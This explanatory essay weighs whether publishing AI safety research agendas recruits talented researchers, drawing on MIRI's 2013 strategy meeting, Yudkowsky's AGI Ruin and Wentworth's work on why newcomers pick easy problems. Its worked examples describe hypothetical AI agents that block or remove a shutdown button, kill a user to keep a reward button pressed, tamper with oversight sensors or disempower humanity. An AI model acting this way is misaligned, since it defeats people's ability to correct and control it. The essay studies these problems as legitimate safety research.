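# Does publishing a technical research agenda help recruit talented people into AI safety?

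## What a research agenda is, and what it would mean for one to recruit people

AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from doing serious harm. A research agenda in this field is a document in which a group lists the problems it thinks people should work on and explains why. One reason to publish an agenda is the hope that able people will read it and start work. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of a small non-profit called the Singularity Institute, wrote in his *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (2012) that when someone comes to believe the subject is important, their first question is often "Okay, so what's the technical research agenda?" When a commenter asked who the document would be for, Muehlhauser answered that it was for every smart person who is fairly persuaded and then asks that question, and that this was a lot of people.

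Since about 2010, people in the field have disagreed about how much an answer to this question would matter. The agenda argument is that a concrete public agenda brings in capable people who would not otherwise have started working on AI safety. The people argument is that a field grows mainly through people who can already find and do the work, regardless of what anyone has written down.

### Friendly AI, the institute and the people

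"Friendly AI" is the early name for advanced AI that reliably does what is good for people. Yudkowsky (2001) set out a book-length design for it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. The short article *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) has the plainest definition, an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) asked more narrowly for benevolent motivations that stay stable while the system improves itself, even if it rewrites its own code a million times. They compared such a system to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill.

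A reader couldn't tell from either definition what to do next, but the 2010 paper does name lines of work for computer scientists, neuroscientists and economists, among others. It also says that the institute was too small to do all of this work. The hope was to "seed" research programmes that outsiders would help carry out, so the plan already included recruitment.

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, according to the EA Forum's reference entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. MIRI (2013) said it changed its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had just bought the institute's annual conference, and that its new website reflected a recent shift from "movement-building" to technical research.

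Much of the early argument is on record because five people met on 27 October 2013 to discuss MIRI's strategy, and MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at MIRI. Muehlhauser was its executive director. He had arrived as an intern in April 2011, and the board offered him the top job later that year, according to MIRI's *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015). Holden Karnofsky was co-chief executive of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. They later co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an agenda for machine-learning researchers.

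Nate Soares, who still worked at Google, was not in the room. He recalled in *Introductions* (Soares, 2015) that he attended his first MIRI workshop that December and had a job offer soon after. He took over from Muehlhauser in June 2015.

### The documents people call agendas

People use the word "agenda" for documents that offer a newcomer quite different things.

A list of open problems is the most demanding to write, because an open problem, in the strict sense, is a question precise enough that people can agree whether an answer solves it. In the transcript of the October 2013 meeting that MIRI (2014) released, Yudkowsky offered what he called a concrete example, which was to exhibit an agent that can modify itself and that keeps its shutdown button through every modification. Steinhardt suggested a formal version, a program that reads a bit every thousand instructions or so and must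 halt if the bit is ever one. Yudkowsky rejected this because it described only the machine on which a mind runs. He wanted an agent that chooses actions by their consequences and would achieve less of its goal if it shut down, but still does not stop a person from pressing the button. After more discussion, Steinhardt said that he saw an easy version, which neither of them found interesting, and a hard version that depended on other unsolved problems. Both saw a difficulty, but they had not agreed on a statement of it that someone else could work on and solve.

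Yudkowsky's "Löbian obstacle" is a better example. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. This is a problem for an agent that must prove its successor safe when the successor reasons in the same system. Yudkowsky valued the problem because it was "crisp enough that other people can work on", which makes it useful for recruiting, and not because he thought it was a big obstacle to building AI.

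In *Open Problems*, a post he later offered as a preview of his proposed document, Muehlhauser asked for a list that would define each problem with some precision, explain how the problems relate to each other, point to existing research and suggest next steps. Such a list gives a newcomer something to work on and some idea of what others have tried.

A research programme from one group also gives the group's reasons for its choices. In MIRI's agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) present six topics and explain how they picked them. They wanted "tractable" problems, meaning concrete ones open to immediate progress, and they left out program verification mainly because a healthy community already worked on it. Such an agenda tells readers what the group would welcome help with, but it is much less useful to readers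 who doubt the group's picture of future AI.

A broad statement of priorities covers more topics in less depth. *Research priorities*, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, spans economics, law, philosophy, computer security and formal methods. An economist can learn from it that the subject has a place for economists, but probably not what specific work to start on.

Funders write research agendas for people who may want money. *Research survey* addresses potential grantees, presents its topics as suggestions, and is not meant to discourage anyone whose relevant idea it leaves out. A formal call for proposals would add a deadline and a budget, but both kinds of document offer newcomers a prospect of pay. The survey's acknowledgements credit Russell, Dewey and Tegmark for the priorities document, Soares and MIRI for their technical agenda, and Muehlhauser for a list of strategic projects. This makes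 influence hard to trace, since a grantee could take up one of MIRI's problems without reading MIRI's agenda.

Newcomers who ask for a research agenda often get a reading or course list. By the strict definition, a bare course list is not an agenda, because it doesn't explain why the problems matter. Louie Helm wrote *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (2013) because people kept asking him what to study. In it he explained that he had first taken Friendly AI for a programming problem and then found that it was mostly mathematics. Soares later replaced Helm's list with *MIRI research guide*, a narrower guide to the prerequisites for MIRI's current work. In the discussion under it, one reader welcomed the recommended order of papers, having been "a bit lost about where to start" on an earlier attempt. Soares warned there that his sketches did not argue for the problems and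 that he had written them for people already inclined to trust MIRI's judgement. One commenter who was not so inclined, and who was writing code towards a general AI in his spare time, called the work irrelevant to him.

### Where a document could act

Recruitment takes several steps, and a person can drop out at any of them:

1. noticing that the field exists
2. judging it worthwhile
3. finding a first task
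4. becoming able to contribute
5. staying in paid or sustained work

Few people come across a technical report about a field they have never heard of, so most agendas probably do little to make people notice the field. A broad statement is more likely to. Soares noted that the open letter from a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico referred its readers to the priorities document, and an open letter reaches more people than a paper on decision theory.

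Whether readers judge the field worthwhile depends on how a document presents the problem as well as on its arguments. In a conversation with Muehlhauser that MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase, Steinhardt said that cultural distance and communication distance might keep other researchers away more than "inferential distance", the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener believes and the conclusion. He would introduce the problem through badly engineered software and people's growing reliance on autonomous systems. A statement of priorities in the language of existing fields suits that approach. A group's own programme can also persuade readers willing to follow the group's reasoning. A list of formal problems that doesn't explain why they matter will persuade hardly anyone.

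Open problems are most useful when someone is already persuaded and needs a first task. Muehlhauser claimed no more than this for his proposed list. He said that it hardly mattered where the institute published it, because staff would email it to particular people who were already interested. Such a list could matter a great deal to someone who has the skills and conviction and lacks only a question, but how many such people there are is a separate question.

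Course lists are meant to help people become able to contribute. MIRI told readers that *A Guide to MIRI's Research* could help them develop the skills to qualify for a workshop. Yudkowsky doubted that reading would be enough to teach the skill he cared about most. He told the October 2013 meeting that he would have written it up as a set of exercises if he could. He thought Benya Fallenstein might be acquiring it after many weeks of working through the problems. Steinhardt cautioned him against judging anyone by the quality of their proposals in the first hundred hours.

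Staying in AI safety depends on salaries, supervisors and colleagues. A funder's document can help with salaries, and an agenda may give a grant applicant something to cite. But to get supervisors and colleagues, a person needs a job offer.

### Counting recruits

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people read an agenda and 20 of them join the field, but 14 of those 20 would have joined anyway because a friend already worked in the field or a book had convinced them. The agenda's counterfactual effect is the difference between the number who joined and the number who would have joined without it, which here is 6 people.

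Now take 1,000 students in the same departments who never opened the document, and suppose that 10 of them joined. The rate is 10% among readers and 1% among the others, a gap of 9 percentage points that looks like a triumph for the agenda. Most of it has another cause. Had there been no agenda, 7% of the readers would still have joined, because people who open a technical report on Friendly AI are unusual to begin with. The gap splits like this:

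(10% − 1%) = (10% − 7%) + (7% − 1%)

The 3 points in the first bracket on the right are the agenda's effect on its readers. The 6 points in the second are a selection effect, a distortion caused by differences between the people one observes and the people one does not. Anyone with good records can find the 10% and the 1%, but not the 7%, and the whole dispute depends on how large the 7% is.

A head count can mislead in other ways. If 2 of the 180 readers who stayed out would have joined if they had never seen the agenda, the net gain falls from 6 to 4. A survey of the field's members would miss those two people because they never joined. Some of the 14 might also have joined two years later without the agenda. They don't count as extra recruits, but the field gained two years of work from each of them.

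Whether an agenda recruits talented people also depends on who counts as talented. At the 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser said one reason MIRI had turned to technical research was that it attracted the very brightest people more easily than strategy work did. Steinhardt thought this was too simple, because people have different relevant skills and he was not sure that mathematicians had the best ones for the job. The same 20 recruits to an agenda full of mathematical logic could therefore meet Muehlhauser's standard but not Steinhardt's.

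### What evidence would tell

The best evidence for the agenda argument would be people who were already persuaded but not working in the field, had no personal tie to the group, and started on a problem from its agenda. A rise in newcomers after publication would also support it, particularly if they chose the listed problems over related ones that nobody had written up. Evidence for the people argument would include a clear list that was public for years without anyone working on its problems, strong researchers who started before any list existed, or a finding that most newcomers came through friends and workshops and read the agenda afterwards.

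Even if a list of formally stated problems failed, that would count against only that kind of agenda. Amodei held that MIRI did not need to state its problems formally. He thought a plain-English account of the problem and why it matters would be enough, because academics know how to formalise. Yudkowsky was not willing to rely on that. He estimated that MIRI would have to solve 50% or 80% of a problem before it could hand the rest to anyone else. If he was right, almost everyone who can write a useful agenda could also do the research, and the agenda argument depends on the people argument being partly true.

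Yudkowsky held a version of both views. He told the same meeting that his strategy was to gather people who could plot out the theoretical problems, and that his next job was to describe a batch of open problems as fast as he could, perhaps posting the first draft on Facebook.

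## The argument that a public list of problems lets newcomers start

The argument that a public list of problems lets newcomers start depends on four claims: some capable people would care about AI safety, they have not started because they can't see a task, a document can show them one, and enough of those who then start will do useful work. If any of these claims is false, the list recruits nobody who will do useful work, and if any is only partly true, it recruits fewer people than its supporters hope.

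### Capable people who would care

Muehlhauser first proposed an open-problems document in April 2011, as an intern, and was still proposing it a year later, when he ran the institute. He said many people asked him for a research agenda, but he gave no number. At least one person roughly like this commented on *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), where Muehlhauser listed ideas for recruiting mathematicians and computer scientists. The commenter, a 20-year-old in his second year of university mathematics, was already convinced that AI risk mattered and was keen to do research. Another commenter had been about to post much the same questions as he had.

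So such people existed, but the student's questions don't fit the agenda argument well. He asked how to find out whether he could be a researcher, how to prove it to the institute, and which mathematics and textbooks to study. He didn't ask for an open problem, and by his own account he lacked the technical depth to work on one. Muehlhauser gave him Louie Helm's email address and a link to some suggestions. The course list that Helm published the next year would have suited him far better than a list of unsolved problems.

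Muehlhauser also wanted to reach people who thought AI risk unimportant. The last idea on his list was to send out "Open Problems in Friendly AI" so that even they would notice some "sexy, interesting problems" and want to work on them. On this version of the argument, newcomers don't have to care about AI safety, because curiosity is enough. One commenter liked the idea but warned that people often find a problem attractive because they think it is important.

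The document was a small part of the plan. Muehlhauser considered Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* one of the institute's best tools for reaching young mathematicians. He also wanted a summer programme for gifted high-school students, costing roughly $30,000, and a network of contacts so that interested students would always have someone to talk to next.

### What stops them from starting

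In 2010, people on LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, argued about whether Friendly AI research contained any tasks. A critic of the institute borrowed a distinction between tasks and problems. Making a peanut butter sandwich is a task for someone who has the ingredients, tools and know-how, but a problem for someone who lacks any of them. The critic called breaking a large goal into concrete tasks "taskification", and argued that nobody had done this finely enough for Friendly AI to allow systematic progress. It was unclear, for example, how anyone would begin getting a future AI to recognise humans as special when nobody knew what such an AI would look like inside.

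The critic was mainly asking whether the research was a cost-effective way to reduce risk, but in the comments also made about the strongest version of the argument for publishing an agenda. The critic predicted that if someone broke the programme down until it looked tractable, interest might surge and academics might solve the problems of their own accord.

Some commenters could already see tasks to work on. One proposed using neuroscience to find out what humans value and how they reason about values, automating that reasoning to get an ideal, and then giving the ideal to an AI as its goal. He saw many concrete tasks in this plan. Another commenter asked why neuroscience would settle questions about the nature of ethics. Someone else proposed starting from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, by working out what information defines a decision problem and then how to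 extract that information from people. The critic could imagine progress on decision theory but doubted that the later stages were feasible without a much more detailed breakdown.

These people could all find something to do without an agenda, but they had trouble convincing each other that their tasks led to Friendly AI. An agenda might still help people in this position if it gave them reasons to prefer one task over another, rather than only listing tasks.

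In the January 2014 conversation that MIRI published, Muehlhauser told Steinhardt that AI researchers he approached would say AI was 300 years away, but when he asked what they had read about it, they had read nothing. Steinhardt didn't think they needed to settle the date, because a researcher can work on the next fundamental issue whether AI is 20 or 100 years off. He advised showing people a well-identified "next core difficulty" and dropping the broad appeal to long-term importance. If he was right, a good list of problems could recruit people who aren't persuaded by arguments about the future.

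Steinhardt also gave an example from program analysis, where researchers are fairly good at proving that a program meets a set of formal requirements. Writing requirements that match what people actually want is much harder. He said that these researchers would be really happy to see progress on this problem, but that few worked on it because they knew it was very hard and saw no good approach. They would therefore learn nothing new from a document that only named the problem. He thought a good measure of progress would attract them, since "people tend to work on what they can evaluate."

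### Putting a task on paper

A list of problems is easy to produce. In the 2010 discussion, one of the institute's Visiting Fellows told the critic that the fellows had lists of hundreds of problems and were starting to combine them into a roadmap. Other commenters were baffled that the fellows had not published any of it. The fellow mentioned caution about publicity and safety, but also explained that the lists came from unfinished brainstorming. The fellows did not know which problems needed solving, or whether they had phrased them correctly. A newcomer who picked one at random could have spent a year on a problem that did not need solving.

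In *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"*, Muehlhauser proposed that Yudkowsky choose the problems and spend a month explaining them on LessWrong, after which a team would rewrite them in academic form. Muehlhauser wanted each problem defined as formally as possible but admitted that some would be hard to define this way. One of his sample problems concerned Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours the simpler ones. The standard version assumes that the predictor is outside the world it predicts, and he wanted a version that doesn't. Another sample problem was to formalise "value extrapolation", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. One reader found the problems really interesting, but the replies also included a doubt that one item was the right problem and a claim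 that an existing theory had dealt with another well enough.

In October 2013 Yudkowsky still had to write the descriptions. Karnofsky had called that month's meeting because he, Steinhardt and Amodei kept agreeing in conversation that MIRI's strategy was bad. According to the transcript MIRI released, the group turned to the statement of problems late in the meeting, after a long argument about who could solve them.

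Steinhardt began with a question from Paul Christiano, a researcher who was working with MIRI. Christiano had asked how an AI with unlimited computing power could acquire a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, that it doesn't know. Steinhardt couldn't state this mathematically, but he thought he could write a reasonable case for it. Yudkowsky tried a version in which the AI learns the function from the brains of a species without gaining a reason to rewrite those brains. He worried that this version was too easy, then decided that it might be worth publishing for that reason. Either someone would show that his solution was wrong, or nobody would find it even though he thought it was easy, and both results would interest him.

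They turned out to have different documents in mind. Steinhardt had taken "write this up" to mean explaining why anyone should care. Yudkowsky thought the main difficulty was coming up with enough well-explained problems. Amodei thought this was the wrong goal and argued for a plain-English account. Yudkowsky allowed that Amodei might be right, but he didn't expect the idea to work, and testing it would take resources.

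Steinhardt expected Yudkowsky's method to attract more people. If MIRI solved 70 or 80 percent of a problem and left the trivial part, he thought many academics would take the easy paper. However, MIRI's summary of the meeting lists both Steinhardt and Amodei as holding that an English description is sufficient. Steinhardt wrote the first draft of that summary and kept his own statements, so he presumably saw no conflict. Academics may understand a problem from a plain description and still prefer to work on one that is nearly solved.

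Yudkowsky agreed with the 80 percent figure as a general model, but he thought that stating the Löbian obstacle had been more like 50 percent of the work. He and a colleague had tried to solve the problem themselves before offering it to anyone else.

If the writer has to do a fraction *f* of the work on each problem, one month of the writer's time creates (1 − *f*)/*f* months of work for other people, assuming everyone works at the same speed. At 80 percent, this is a quarter of a month. At 50 percent, it is a full month. If Amodei was right and a description takes only 5 percent of the work, it is 19 months. If Yudkowsky's 80 percent is right, writing problems down is a poor use of a researcher's time unless some of the people who finish the easy part stay and learn to do the rest.

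### The Löbian obstacle

The Löbian obstacle was Yudkowsky's best example of a problem that others could take up. An agent that approves its successor's actions in advance, without checking every proof, needs a guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true.

An agent can't have this guarantee about a successor that uses the same formal system, if that system is consistent. Löb's theorem says that, for any statement P, if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. An agent that could vouch for all of the system's proofs could do so when P is "0 = 1", and the system would then prove that 0 = 1. The agent can vouch for a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor faces the same limit, so each generation has to use a weaker system than the one before.

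A logician can start looking for a way around this obstacle without accepting anything about the future of AI. Yudkowsky wanted to understand how an agent can reason about itself, and the obstacle was a specific failure in existing attempts to formalise such reasoning. He told the meeting that the eventual theory might never run into it, or that it might have a simple solution nobody had thought of. He gave Christiano's work on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements as an example of a possible way around it, since the trouble might come from demanding infinite precision. That work had come out of a MIRI workshop in November 2012, so it is poor evidence that strangers pick up published problems.

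At the meeting, Steinhardt described the obstacle as a difficulty that probably any solution would have to overcome, and Yudkowsky told him it wasn't. Steinhardt then recalled that Yudkowsky had often called it "not a big obstacle". He had misunderstood this each time to mean a small obstacle that people would need to clear, and hadn't considered that it might not be an obstacle at all. He had only skimmed the paper in which Yudkowsky gave examples of ways around it. Yudkowsky couldn't understand why this was so hard to get across.

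Steinhardt knew the subject and had heard the explanation in person, so a stranger with only a document would probably do worse. A machine-learning researcher may naturally assume that a group publishes a problem because it is central to the group's work. If that researcher also doubts that AI will run on logical proofs, they may reject the whole field because of an example that its author chose for being easy to start on. Steinhardt was much more excited by the question about acquiring a utility function, which nobody in the room could state as precisely.

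### From "build a Friendly AI" to a shutdown button

Near the end of the transcript that MIRI released, Yudkowsky and Steinhardt tried to turn part of Friendly AI into a problem someone could start working on. A Friendly AI should, among other things, let people switch it off, and this requirement led Yudkowsky to the idea of an agent that keeps its shutdown button through every self-modification.

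Steinhardt said that he would be somewhat surprised if known techniques didn't solve this problem. They do solve it as literally stated, because a program can reproduce a full description of itself, which is called quining, and so can copy the button's code into each new version. Yudkowsky agreed but explained that he meant something harder. He wanted an agent that could pursue a goal such as building the highest possible stack of red blocks, yet have no reason to get rid of the button. The difficulty is that shutting down such an agent would leave the stack lower, which gives it a reason to remove the button.

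Steinhardt then generalised his program that must halt when a certain bit is one, proposing a way to run any algorithm with that guarantee at no less than half its normal speed. Yudkowsky objected that a mind running on such a machine would build itself a new machine without the guarantee as soon as it could. In Steinhardt's next version, the agent's goal was to get the highest utility it could while always keeping a shutdown button. Yudkowsky asked whether the agent could meet this condition by keeping the button but holding a hand in front of it.

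In Steinhardt's versions, the shutdown signal arrives and the agent has no way to influence it. Yudkowsky called this a Cartesian boundary, a hard line in the agent's model between itself and everything else. A real AI would be in the same world as its button and the people who press it. Steinhardt thought nobody could make much progress on the realistic problem before working out how an agent can reason sensibly about a world that includes the agent itself.

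Yudkowsky tried to avoid this difficulty with a simpler world. A light in the sky sometimes comes on, for reasons outside the agent's control. The agent can shut down when it sees the light, or it can modify itself so that the light no longer affects it. The task is to describe an agent that pursues its goal and could remove its response to the light but doesn't. He was willing to postpone the case in which other agents control the light and the first agent could interfere with them. A finished design would have to cover that case too, since it should protect the AI from a falling meteorite but not from a programmer's intervention.

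This was the closest Steinhardt and Yudkowsky came to a problem that a newcomer could work on. Steinhardt thought it was the same as what he had been proposing. He was certain that researchers in program verification had solved minor variations of it, but he was less confident about an agent that also maximises utility. Yudkowsky called this a very preliminary engagement and asked again whether an agent that could see a person reaching for the button would block them. Steinhardt agreed that it would, and Yudkowsky told him to solve that problem.

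They still disagreed about whether the problem was ready to work on. Steinhardt could explain why the hard version was important, but he couldn't make a convincing case for starting on it because he didn't think it was the right problem to work on now. Yudkowsky thought this sounded as if the problem wasn't crisp enough yet. Steinhardt thought a crisp statement was possible but would have to include those of several other unsolved problems. He would solve the easy version first to check he had understood it, then look at why the hard version ran into trouble, and choose one difficulty that didn't depend on many others. Yudkowsky found this reasonable and said he had got from "build a Friendly AI" to the shutdown button in much the same way. They agreed on how to break a goal down, but Steinhardt thought this one needed breaking down further before anyone should start.

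The exchange gives some support to Amodei, who expected academics to be able to turn a sentence in English into formal problems. Steinhardt produced several formal versions on the spot, but all of them missed the difficulty that Yudkowsky cared about. A reader with only the original sentence might well have written the self-copying program and stopped there. Steinhardt made progress because Yudkowsky was there to object, and a writer can include only the objections he has already thought of. A newcomer would learn more about the shutdown problem from this transcript than from a precise statement of it, so an agenda would be more useful if it also described the failed attempts and what was wrong with each.

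### Whether the newcomers' work would be useful

By January 2014 experience had undermined Muehlhauser's hope of attracting people who didn't care about AI risk. In the conversation that MIRI published, he told Steinhardt that the staff were learning from the workshops how much a researcher's purpose matters. Someone who asks how an AI would use a result works on different parts of a problem from someone who wants an interesting puzzle or a paper for a mathematics journal. The second kind of researcher could work all day on something very close to MIRI's interests and produce nothing of discernible value for Friendly AI. By far the most novel progress had come from people who explicitly had Friendly AI in mind, so he still had to get people to care about it.

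Muehlhauser's account is more believable because it goes against his own earlier proposal. It is still thin evidence, since he gave no count of people or results, and MIRI itself judged what had value. The participants who kept Friendly AI in mind may also have spent the most time with MIRI's staff. Steinhardt, who didn't think decision theory was likely to be relevant to AI safety, might have judged the same work quite differently.

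Steinhardt expected the trouble to depend on the topic and to be smaller for program synthesis, in which software writes programs from a specification, because more people can see how it relates to safety. Muehlhauser thought program synthesis might be more likely to prove useful than the decision theory work, though he wasn't sure. On problems like this, a merely curious researcher and one worried about AI might do much the same work, so the hope of 2012 looks more reasonable.

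Steinhardt also suggested arranging problems on a scale, from those in the systems of the time to those in systems a few decades later, so that people could start with the easy ones. He acknowledged that the easy problems may need entirely different work from the hard ones, and Muehlhauser thought this would be pretty common. Engineers can test a self-driving car, switch it off, adjust it and test it again, but Muehlhauser didn't expect this to be possible with a self-improving AI. A newcomer could therefore do excellent work on self-driving cars for years without getting closer to solving the problem MIRI wanted help with, although both men thought some insights would carry over.

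## The argument that a field is built by people who can already do the work

People who doubt that agendas bring in useful researchers think AI safety is short of judgement, meaning the ability to see which problems matter and where a proposed solution would fail. On this view, publishing an agenda makes little difference, because people with good judgement find good problems without help and judgement is hard to teach in writing. Newcomers who lack it will choose badly from any list and may spend years on the wrong problem, or they will solve a listed problem in a way that misses the reason it was listed.

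The exchange about the shutdown button makes this plausible, since even Steinhardt needed Yudkowsky's objections to find the real difficulty.

However, the argument leaves out people between the two groups, who would recognise a good problem if shown one but wouldn't have thought of it themselves. A doctoral student whose supervisor suggests a first topic is often in this position. An agenda could help such people a great deal, so the argument depends on there being few of them.

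### The skill that Yudkowsky could not write down

After lunch at the October 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky returned to the question of what made him suited to these problems. According to the transcript, he mostly didn't know. He had written up many reasoning skills for other people, but this ability was more like the method he had used to work those skills out.

Karnofsky already thought part of the answer was that even brilliant academics choose their problems somewhat at random, and that few people have "cause neutrality", the willingness to pick a cause by how much it matters. Yudkowsky said there were about five other such factors, and Muehlhauser pressed him to guess what they were.

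Yudkowsky's main guess was a habit from computer security, where cryptographers who invent an algorithm next try to break it. He said that almost nobody did this with Friendly AI. People would look at AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent, and not notice that it would kill its user to keep its own reward button pressed. When he was starting out, he went through about ten rounds of inventing a theory and seeing why it would fail before he arrived at *Creating Friendly AI*. By 2013 he thought that design was bad too, but other people had not done even the first ten rounds.

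Steinhardt doubted that the habit of criticising one's own ideas was so rare, since his adviser often yelled at him for not doing it enough. Karnofsky said that a field can have the skill even if its individual members don't, and Yudkowsky agreed that scientists have an incentive to criticise each other's theories. If they are right, not every newcomer needs to find the flaws in their own proposals, as long as enough other people read them.

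Karnofsky wanted this sort of field. He told Yudkowsky that the problem was too hard for any team Yudkowsky trained himself. He said it needed a decentralised, diverse community of brilliant academics, and that MIRI should try to make it a field like string theory. Yudkowsky would have found this more attractive if he had seen a way for everyone to learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody learning to build an ordinary one five years earlier.

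Amodei thought the reasoning was circular. Yudkowsky's evidence for a rare skill was that he thought well about Friendly AI and others did not, but part of the group's debate was whether people needed to think about it his way. Amodei asked for an example from any other subject in which Yudkowsky had the skill and others lacked it. Yudkowsky's only example was computer security, where other people have the skill. Steinhardt similarly worried that Yudkowsky judged people by whether they agreed with things he considered obvious. Yudkowsky could see why it looked that way from outside, but without results that everyone accepted, he had no independent way to show that this impression was wrong.

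Karnofsky was one of the disputed cases. He had once suggested that an advanced AI might work like Google Maps, showing people a plan and leaving the decision to them. Yudkowsky cited this as a proposal whose inventor had not attacked it. Karnofsky replied that he had looked for flaws, asked other people for them and found their answers unconvincing, and that he had offered the idea for discussion, not as a design. Amodei called it absurd to say that Karnofsky couldn't criticise himself, and Yudkowsky agreed that GiveWell was extremely self-critical. Amodei guessed that Karnofsky had put about 15 hours of thought into the subject. Someone can evidently be in the habit of criticising their own ideas in their own work and still appear to lack that habit in a subject they have barely studied.

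Steinhardt therefore advised Yudkowsky to look at people's more general skills during the first hundred hours. Nobody would compare Yudkowsky with a machine-learning researcher by asking both to implement an algorithm, because Yudkowsky had never spent time learning to do that. Muehlhauser added that very few people had decided to make thinking about Friendly AI close to a full-time job, so there was almost nobody to judge.

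Yudkowsky partly conceded this, answering "Plausibly not" when Karnofsky predicted that a lack of self-criticism would not be much of an obstacle once good people took up the problem. He also called it a straw man to say he was claiming innate qualities that others lacked. On reflection, he thought he had not been especially self-critical as a beginner, but had assumed the problem was very hard, so nothing he came up with so easily could be the solution.

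That correction helps the case for an agenda. A habit of mind may take years to teach, but an author can write that a problem is much harder than it looks and describe ten ideas that fail. Readers may not believe it. Yudkowsky had trouble getting Steinhardt to take in a simpler point about the Löbian obstacle.

Yudkowsky named only Fallenstein as someone who might be acquiring the skill, and said he would believe it when he saw it. Karnofsky still thought that people lacked the other skills because they lacked interest, but he admitted that neither his view nor Yudkowsky's could be tested.

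### Writing the list from scratch

Yudkowsky was far more pessimistic by the time he wrote MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Several of the last points concern who can do research on alignment, the work of making an AI pursue what people want. He wrote that reading the list could not make anyone a core researcher, and that to be his peer, a person would have to be able to write it from scratch, unprompted.

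Yudkowsky's reason was that some of his analysis was certainly mistaken, and that finding and fixing the mistakes would take the same ability as writing the document. He had put off writing it for about five years, and nobody else had produced one. He allowed that somebody might have had the knowledge but been unable to write it up, though he wasn't hopeful. He said he had tried very hard to replace himself and still did not know how to train others to notice lethal difficulties unprompted.

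Yudkowsky also doubted that money would help. Geniuses are easy to identify in fields with quick, clear feedback, but they might not do equally good work without it. He argued that paying them $5 million each would therefore not produce great alignment research, and that the funders could not tell good work from bad without his help. He conceded that very talented people had better odds than a random person, especially if they were in their twenties, interested and had "done their reading". The last condition makes this a significant concession, because someone has to write the material they read.

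A LessWrong commenter on *AGI Ruin* took Yudkowsky's main complaint to be that nobody else was finding new difficulties to add. The commenter admired "Risks from Learned Optimization", a paper on how training could produce a system with goals of its own, but remembered it as work that had been prompted, and imagined that Yudkowsky saw it as a more publishable version of an idea he already had. The commenter also thought that Yudkowsky's claim to have worked everything out without prompting didn't quite fit his own written account of his intellectual history.

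Yudkowsky's test is flawed as an argument about recruitment because anyone who starts from an agenda has had a prompt and so cannot pass, however good their later work. A reader who solved a listed problem and then discovered a difficulty that Yudkowsky missed would have the ability he cared about, despite having started from an agenda. The fact that other researchers didn't write such a list is also weak evidence that they couldn't, because they may not have thought it worth their time.

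Paul Christiano, who had worked with MIRI in 2013, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He agreed that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that such systems could plausibly exist soon, but he also listed 27 disagreements. Both men had spent years on the problem and took the danger seriously, yet they differed widely on the details. If judgement were one ability that a few people have, those people should agree more often. Yudkowsky could reply that Christiano lacks this ability, but Amodei's objection would then apply again.

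In the same MIRI essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he would expect a world that survives to have a written plan that was not secret, and half of the people who had been going into string theory to have moved to alignment and made real progress. So he thought that more than a few people might have been able to do the work but were in other fields, which is close to what Karnofsky had told him nine years earlier.

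### Why newcomers choose easy problems

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, offered a different explanation of why a larger field had not made more progress. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), he compared most safety researchers to the drunk in the joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He assumed that they were "streetlighting", or working on easy problems that don't need to be solved for humanity to survive, and asked how this had happened.

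His main answer was selection. He imagined two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

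The effect could be strong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one, and that after six months 2 people working on the hard problem and 30 working on the easy one have results. If funders renew only those with results, 32 people remain, and 94% of them work on the easy problem. This drift doesn't require poor judgement, and Alice's judgement was excellent. An agenda with problems of mixed difficulty would not stop the drift, and Steinhardt's idea of letting people start with easy problems could speed it up unless someone later moved them to harder ones. Wentworth acknowledged that the model doesn't establish whether the easy problems are the right ones.

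He thought selection was only part of the explanation, because individual newcomers also turn away from hard problems. His example was Carol, who is studying ELK when she realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders for a few seconds how to do without reliable sensors, sees no place to start, and goes back to something easier, then finds a reason why the easier work is useful. One commenter asked whether this happens, since people in the field reward anyone who points out a new difficulty. Another was sure it does, and remembered researchers saying openly that the real problems were too hard and that they had to make a living.

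Wentworth's remedy was to recruit different people. He blamed the student clubs of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can, for bringing in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He thought that seeing how to approach the hard problems takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, though not the credential, since he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He had tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He also wanted the recruited physicists to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that its habits would not lead them towards easy work.

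The replies under *The Field of AI Alignment* challenged almost every step of its argument. Someone from MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, said that undergraduates made up only about 20% of its participants over roughly the last four rounds. Personal recommendations were the largest source of applicants in the latest round, and safety student groups came sixth. These figures weaken Wentworth's account of the pipeline but don't refute it, because someone who joined a student group at 19 could apply at 24 on a friend's recommendation.

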